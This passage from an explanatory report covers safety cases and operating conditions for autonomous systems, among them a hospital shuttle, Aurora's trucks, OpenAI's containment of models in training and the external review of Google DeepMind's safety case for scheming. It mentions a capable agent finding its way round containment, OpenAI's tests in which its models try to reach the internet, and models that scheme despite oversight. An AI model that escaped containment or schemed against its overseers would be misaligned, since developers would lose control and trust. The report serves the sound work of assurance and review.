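whatever the links between their failures. With 99% for each layer, the result is at least 97%. The shuttle's standard of fewer than one failure in 10,000 would need about 1 in 30,000 from each layer. By the rule of three, that takes about 90,000 clean runs per layer. But Bensalem and colleagues warn that an agent's steps depend on one another, so standard statistics do not directly apply, and that the developer has to estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes.

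The position paper argues that no single filter can do all three jobs, because the necessary information arrives at different times. This is convincing for a robot, but the third layer has much less to do for the booking agent, which moves nothing. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so the case for its proposal depends on the reasoning.

| Kind of condition | Tuan and Sanyal | Bensalem and colleagues |
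|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | A list of permitted actions | Permitted actions and tools, which can shrink when conditions worsen |
| Data | Subject areas only | What the agent can sense, and privacy limits |
| Users | No separate item | Authorised requests, with limits that depend on the user's role |
| Oversight | Four levels of autonomy | A level of autonomy that can fall during operation |
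| Duration | No separate item | A maximum run before a checkpoint |

The second column of conditions is too short for the booking agent, because the hospital could approve the agent for single requests and then run it overnight without leaving the envelope. But the hospital would also want its approval to become invalid when anyone changes the code, the model or the ontology, as Tuan and Sanyal's certificate does.

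### What developers now commit to

OpenAI has recently started to write safety cases, beginning with training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Training is a sensible place to begin because it runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can both state the conditions and enforce them.

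OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for its capabilities and access. In research, the main condition is isolation. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of containment. As a model gains access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and the controls around it.

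These conditions govern access to the model, in line with the argument about misuse. The hospital cannot use them to answer its question, because a model safe enough to release may still be bad at booking trips for patients with dementia. Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming similarly focused on its own premises. Barrett and colleagues published their finding about component safety cases in August, before either of OpenAI's autumn documents, but OpenAI's guidelines for training runs do not fill that gap.

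OpenAI's containment also shows that a capable agent, unlike a shuttle, may find a way round its limits while pursuing a task. OpenAI concluded from an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the containment. For such a model, "no internet access" has to be a claim in the safety case rather than an assumption, with the results of those attempts as evidence. A stronger model needs new attempts.

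### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close accounts, filter requests and withdraw the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy. The developer can still write conditions into a licence, but these are only instructions, and the developer may never learn who has ignored them. Users can remove filters and retrain the model. The developer also cannot narrow the conditions for every copy within a day, as Waymo did for its fleet after the flood, because the copies are on other people's computers.

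Publishing a model's weights limits the safety arguments available to its developer. McDermid and colleagues summarise earlier work that distinguishes, among others, arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls prevent it from doing so, and that it can be trusted to behave. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on its own controls, or much on the model's good behaviour, which a user may train away. That leaves the argument that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, which has to cover modified copies as well as the original. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. If they are right, a developer cannot make a convincing safety case for publishing the weights of such a system by listing conditions of use.

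Weight theft can cause the same problem for a developer that never intended to publish its model, because conditions that depend on the developer's servers do not apply to a stolen copy. A safety case that relies on controlled access should therefore include a claim that nobody can steal the weights, and evidence for that claim. Google DeepMind's framework includes security measures against such theft.

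For accidents, open weights are less of a problem and can even help. If the hospital runs its booking agent on a downloaded model, it can enforce all six kinds of condition itself, and the model changes only when the hospital chooses, whereas the developer of a hosted model may replace the version that the hospital tested. Running a downloaded model also means that the hospital has to do more itself, including monitoring and security updates, and it still needs the developer to describe how the model fails. That description is the most useful thing the developer of an open-weight model can publish about conditions, since a customer who wants to stay safe can act on it without enforcement.

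## Reviewing a statement of conditions

Before the shuttle carries patients, somebody at the hospital has to accept or reject its safety case. That person probably can't check the braking calculation or the camera software, but can judge whether the stated conditions are clear enough to support a decision. In 2026, outside reviewers examined the safety cases of a general-purpose AI model and a driverless truck. How much they published about the conditions they found differed greatly between the two.

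### The review of Google DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) assesses Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming, which covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. To counter the developer's natural bias, the reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

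The main claim is that "model X", used in "deployment Y", could not cause severe harm. The claim is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not determine exactly what any of the three main terms meant.

"Model X" might be the language model alone, or the language model together with its memory, its tools and the software that lets it act as an agent. The published case has no model of the assured system, meaning a description of the system's parts and boundary. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether tests of the language model apply to the system the staff will use.

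The case calls "Deployment Y" an "internal deployment" but does not define that term either. It could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or within all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. The case also does not specify which teams would use the model, for which tasks and under whose oversight. A mistake in a research team's experiment has very different consequences from one in an Android update, so the reviewers could not judge how strong the evidence needed to be.

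"Severe harm" has no threshold. In a separate paper, Google DeepMind described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on one, the developer has to specify what its own safety case covers. They are right, because a company can report how much harm its evidence rules out and still leave the public to decide how much is tolerable. To continue, the reviewers defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

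The claim in the diagram also covers severe harm of any kind, although the surrounding text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the broader scope to be deliberate, because Google DeepMind expected its oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. But they could not tell whether the case covered honest mistakes or people misusing a scheming model.

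Google DeepMind did set a time limit on the case, which was meant to cover the model's "immediate successors" within four months. But it specified no measurable result or change that would end the case's validity sooner. This matters because some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a model more useful, and the developer is trying to improve them. The shuttle's developer would be in the same position if it based its safety case on a low top speed while working to raise that speed.

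### How harsh the findings are

The reviewers called the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and commended Google DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They thought the argument was more open about its structure, and about some of the doubts that could defeat it, than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind.

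The reviewers also could not tell what the safety case was for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, the summary published with the model, cites the safety case, but Google DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation, and it remained unclear whether the case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5.

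How serious the gaps are depends on the purpose of Google DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers judged it as support for a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant it as a research sketch, "model X" is a reasonable placeholder for other developers to fill in. If the case helped to justify a release, the placeholder fails to identify the system that was approved. One sentence about the case's purpose would have settled this. The reviewers also worked from published documents, so Google DeepMind may have had a system model that they never saw.

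Reviewers with less than four person-months available can still learn from this review. Many of the problems were apparent in the first week of reading, at least once the six reviewers had pooled their notes. With closer contact with the case's writers, they could have sent it back then and asked for the missing material. How much each reviewer noticed depended on their experience with AI and safety assurance, so a hospital board would benefit from including a reader with some of that experience.

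### The audit of Aurora's trucks

Aurora runs driverless freight trucks in the southern United States. Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case. The auditors examined the structure of the whole case and chose a sample of its claims to check. They compared the case with the safety elements set out by NHTSA and with industry standards, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. They concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

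Aurora hired Edge Case to do the audit, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that Urmson does not choose its projects or review or influence its reports. That rules out direct interference, but the auditors still knew that they were assessing a company run by one of their own directors. Their conclusion may still be right, but the tie means that outsiders need to see the reasons for it. The announcement includes neither the findings nor a list of the claims examined.

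The size of the sample matters too. According to Aurora (2022), its safety case for driving without a person on board had almost 500 claims. If five of 500 claims are defective and an auditor picks 50 at random, the auditor has a 59% chance of missing all five. Auditors can do much better by choosing the riskiest claims, as Edge Case may have done. The trade press report *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* calls the sample "representative", a word that does not appear in Edge Case's announcement.

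### What the public can learn about Aurora's ODD

Some of Aurora's limits are public, and anyone could check them. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives a top speed of 75 mph and shows the terminals at each end of the company's routes. For the launch of its driverless service, Aurora set wind limits of 25 mph sustained and 35 mph for gusts.

The entry for other weather is circular because it covers any weather in which Aurora understands how its driving system will behave. It gives light to medium rain as an example. Nobody outside Aurora can use that to decide whether tonight's fog is inside the ODD, and the entry gets wider whenever Aurora's engineers become more confident. The trucks do not run on icy roads, but this exclusion appears eight pages after the main list, as an example of a known hazard.

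In February 2026, Aurora (2026) announced that its trucks could now drive themselves through rain, fog and heavy wind. It gave no thresholds for any of the three. The change is a large one, since bad weather had constrained the driverless service in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. (That is not a measure of coverage, because a constrained truck may have been delayed rather than cancelled.)

Aurora hired Edge Case in the same quarter, but the audit announcement does not mention the ODD. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* says the company plans separate safety cases for different uses, vehicles and ODDs. The announcement does not identify which one the auditors read, so the public cannot tell whether they examined the move into fog. They may well have seen exact limits, because they had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. The DeepMind reviewers suggest a compromise for confidential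 material, in which the developer states that it exists, explains its role in the argument and shows it to trusted reviewers. A fog limit does not seem to need even that much secrecy.

An audit can also approve a company's procedures without testing whether a particular condition is realistic. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. For remote assistance, the auditors reviewed training and working practices, spent several days on site and found that Waymo followed industry best practice. A month later, the San Francisco power cut produced more requests than Waymo's remote staff could handle promptly. The audit may have been accurate about everything it covered, but Waymo did not say in its announcement whether the auditors had compared staff numbers with unusually high demand.

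### Whether the conditions come too late

A reviewer who sees the conditions only when the system is finished can do little except accept them or reject the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that this is a general fault in safety cases for frontier AI. In their view, developers mostly build the model first, test it, and call it safe to deploy because they found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the safety argument. A similar argument for an AI model would include early decisions about training, such as limiting its ability to help with weapons.

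This criticism is convincing for operating conditions. If the shuttle's developer writes down the rain limit before choosing the sensors, it can compare the limit with the local weather, see that 20 of the 200 daily trips fall outside it, and buy better sensors. If it writes the limit after the final tests, the limit only records what the shuttle could handle, and the hospital loses those trips. The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems has developers define and validate a model of the operational domain in the first stage, before they define the operating scenarios.

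The work that Feakins and colleagues criticise is less one-sided than their summary suggests, as they partly acknowledge. Clymer and colleagues, whose framework influenced many later safety cases, focus on deployment but note that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. Hilton and colleagues propose separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the first phase of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another, but a separate case for training is at least written before the model is finished.

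Before training, nobody knows exactly what a general-purpose model will be able to do. This limits how early a developer can write the conditions, and the safety case has to rely more on late tests than an engine's does. The developer can still write a first version early and revise it. A reviewer can ask for the date of that version and for one design decision that it changed. If there is none, the developer probably wrote the conditions to fit the finished system.

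### Eight checks

The following procedure needs no special software and only a little mathematics.

1. Before reading the developer's list, write a short one with somebody who works where the system will operate. Then compare the two. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this order because a developer's list influences what its readers think of.
2. Find the decision that the statement supports, the claim it makes, and the version and boundary of the system it covers.
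3. Describe a borderline situation to two colleagues and ask each whether it is inside the conditions. If they disagree, an entry probably lacks a quantity, a range or a way to measure it.
4. Choose something the statement does not mention and try to work out whether it is inside or outside.
5. Look for the date, change or result that would end the statement's validity.
6. Ask what share of real use falls inside the conditions, and what happens to the rest.
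7. Ask what supports each condition. A claim needs evidence, and an assumption needs the agreement of whoever has to keep it true.
8. Follow one ODD exit from beginning to end, noting who or what detects it, how long that takes and what the fallback does.

A reviewer can do checks 2 to 5 from the text alone, perhaps in an hour. If the statement fails any of them, it should go back to the developer before anyone spends time on the rest.

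Check 7 has to be strict, because small doubts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety argument and finds that 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each part. If the shuttle's argument depends on ten independent conditions and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The figure would be higher if some conditions had a backup, such as a laser scanner that works when the camera does not. A reviewer who hears "that's probably fine" about several conditions should therefore ask which of them have a backup.

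### The checks applied to the shuttle

Suppose the hospital receives this paragraph:

> The shuttle is safe on the hospital campus in normal weather and does not run in heavy rain. The hospital keeps its hedges short. A remote worker deals with anything unusual. These conditions cover almost all expected use, and the developer will review them regularly.

It reads well, and it fails all eight checks.

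| Check | Defect |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate list | A porter's list includes ambulances, whose drivers expect other vehicles to pull over. The paragraph leaves them out. |
| 2. Decision and system | There is no decision, software version or route, and "safe" has no failure rate. |
| 3. Borderline situation | In rain of 4 mm an hour, one colleague would run the shuttle and another would stop it. |
| 4. Omissions | Ice could be inside or outside. "The hospital campus" includes the road beside the new wing, where builders are moving a kerb. |
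| 5. End of validity | "Regularly" sets no date, and no event triggers a review. |
| 6. Coverage | "Almost all" is wrong, because 10% of trips take place in heavier rain. |
| 7. Support | Nobody has asked the gardeners whether they will keep the hedge short, or how short. |
| 8. ODD exit | Nothing measures the rain, and the remote worker needs two minutes for each request. |

After correction, the text might be:

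> This statement supports the hospital's decision on whether to open the shuttle service to patients. It covers five shuttles with software version 5.2 on the 6 km route in map version 4, which avoids the road beside the new wing. Within the conditions below, the shuttles have fewer than one safety-relevant failure per 10,000 trips. The weather must be dry, or rain must be no more than 2.5 mm an hour, averaged over two minutes by the depot gauge. At 2.4 mm an hour, the shuttles slow to walking pace and stop at the next marked place without waiting for the remote worker. The road must be paved and free of ice, but it can be dry or wet. If any road sensor on the route reads below 3 °C, shuttles in the depot stay there and the others stop at the next marked place. Any weather or road surface not listed is outside the conditions. The hedge within 15 m of the crossing can be up to 70 cm tall.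 The head gardener has agreed in writing to measure it every two weeks from April to October. If it is taller, the shuttles pass at walking pace until somebody trims it. The remote worker can receive up to 30 requests an hour. Above that, the shift supervisor takes shuttles off the route. We assume that ambulance drivers know the shuttle will not pull over, and the ambulance service has agreed in writing to brief them. The rain limit excludes about 20 of the 200 daily trips, and a minibus with a driver will carry those passengers. Each month, we will report the share of planned trips on which every condition held. This statement expires after 12 months, or sooner if anyone changes the software, the route or the number of shuttles, or if the monitors miss ten or more ODD exits in a month. Annex B contains the test logs, gauge records and signed agreements.

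The new version is several times as long, but a hospital manager can now disagree with a particular entry. This version may still lack a condition that neither the developer nor the porter thought of.

A reviewer can approve the planned operation, attach restrictions to it or postpone it, as Aurora's internal board of senior managers can. If Annex B lacks the gardener's agreement, the hospital could approve the service on the condition that shuttles always pass the crossing at walking pace. If it lacks the gauge records, the hospital should postpone the opening, because nearly two thirds of the failures in an all-weather service would happen in the rain that the gauge is meant to detect.
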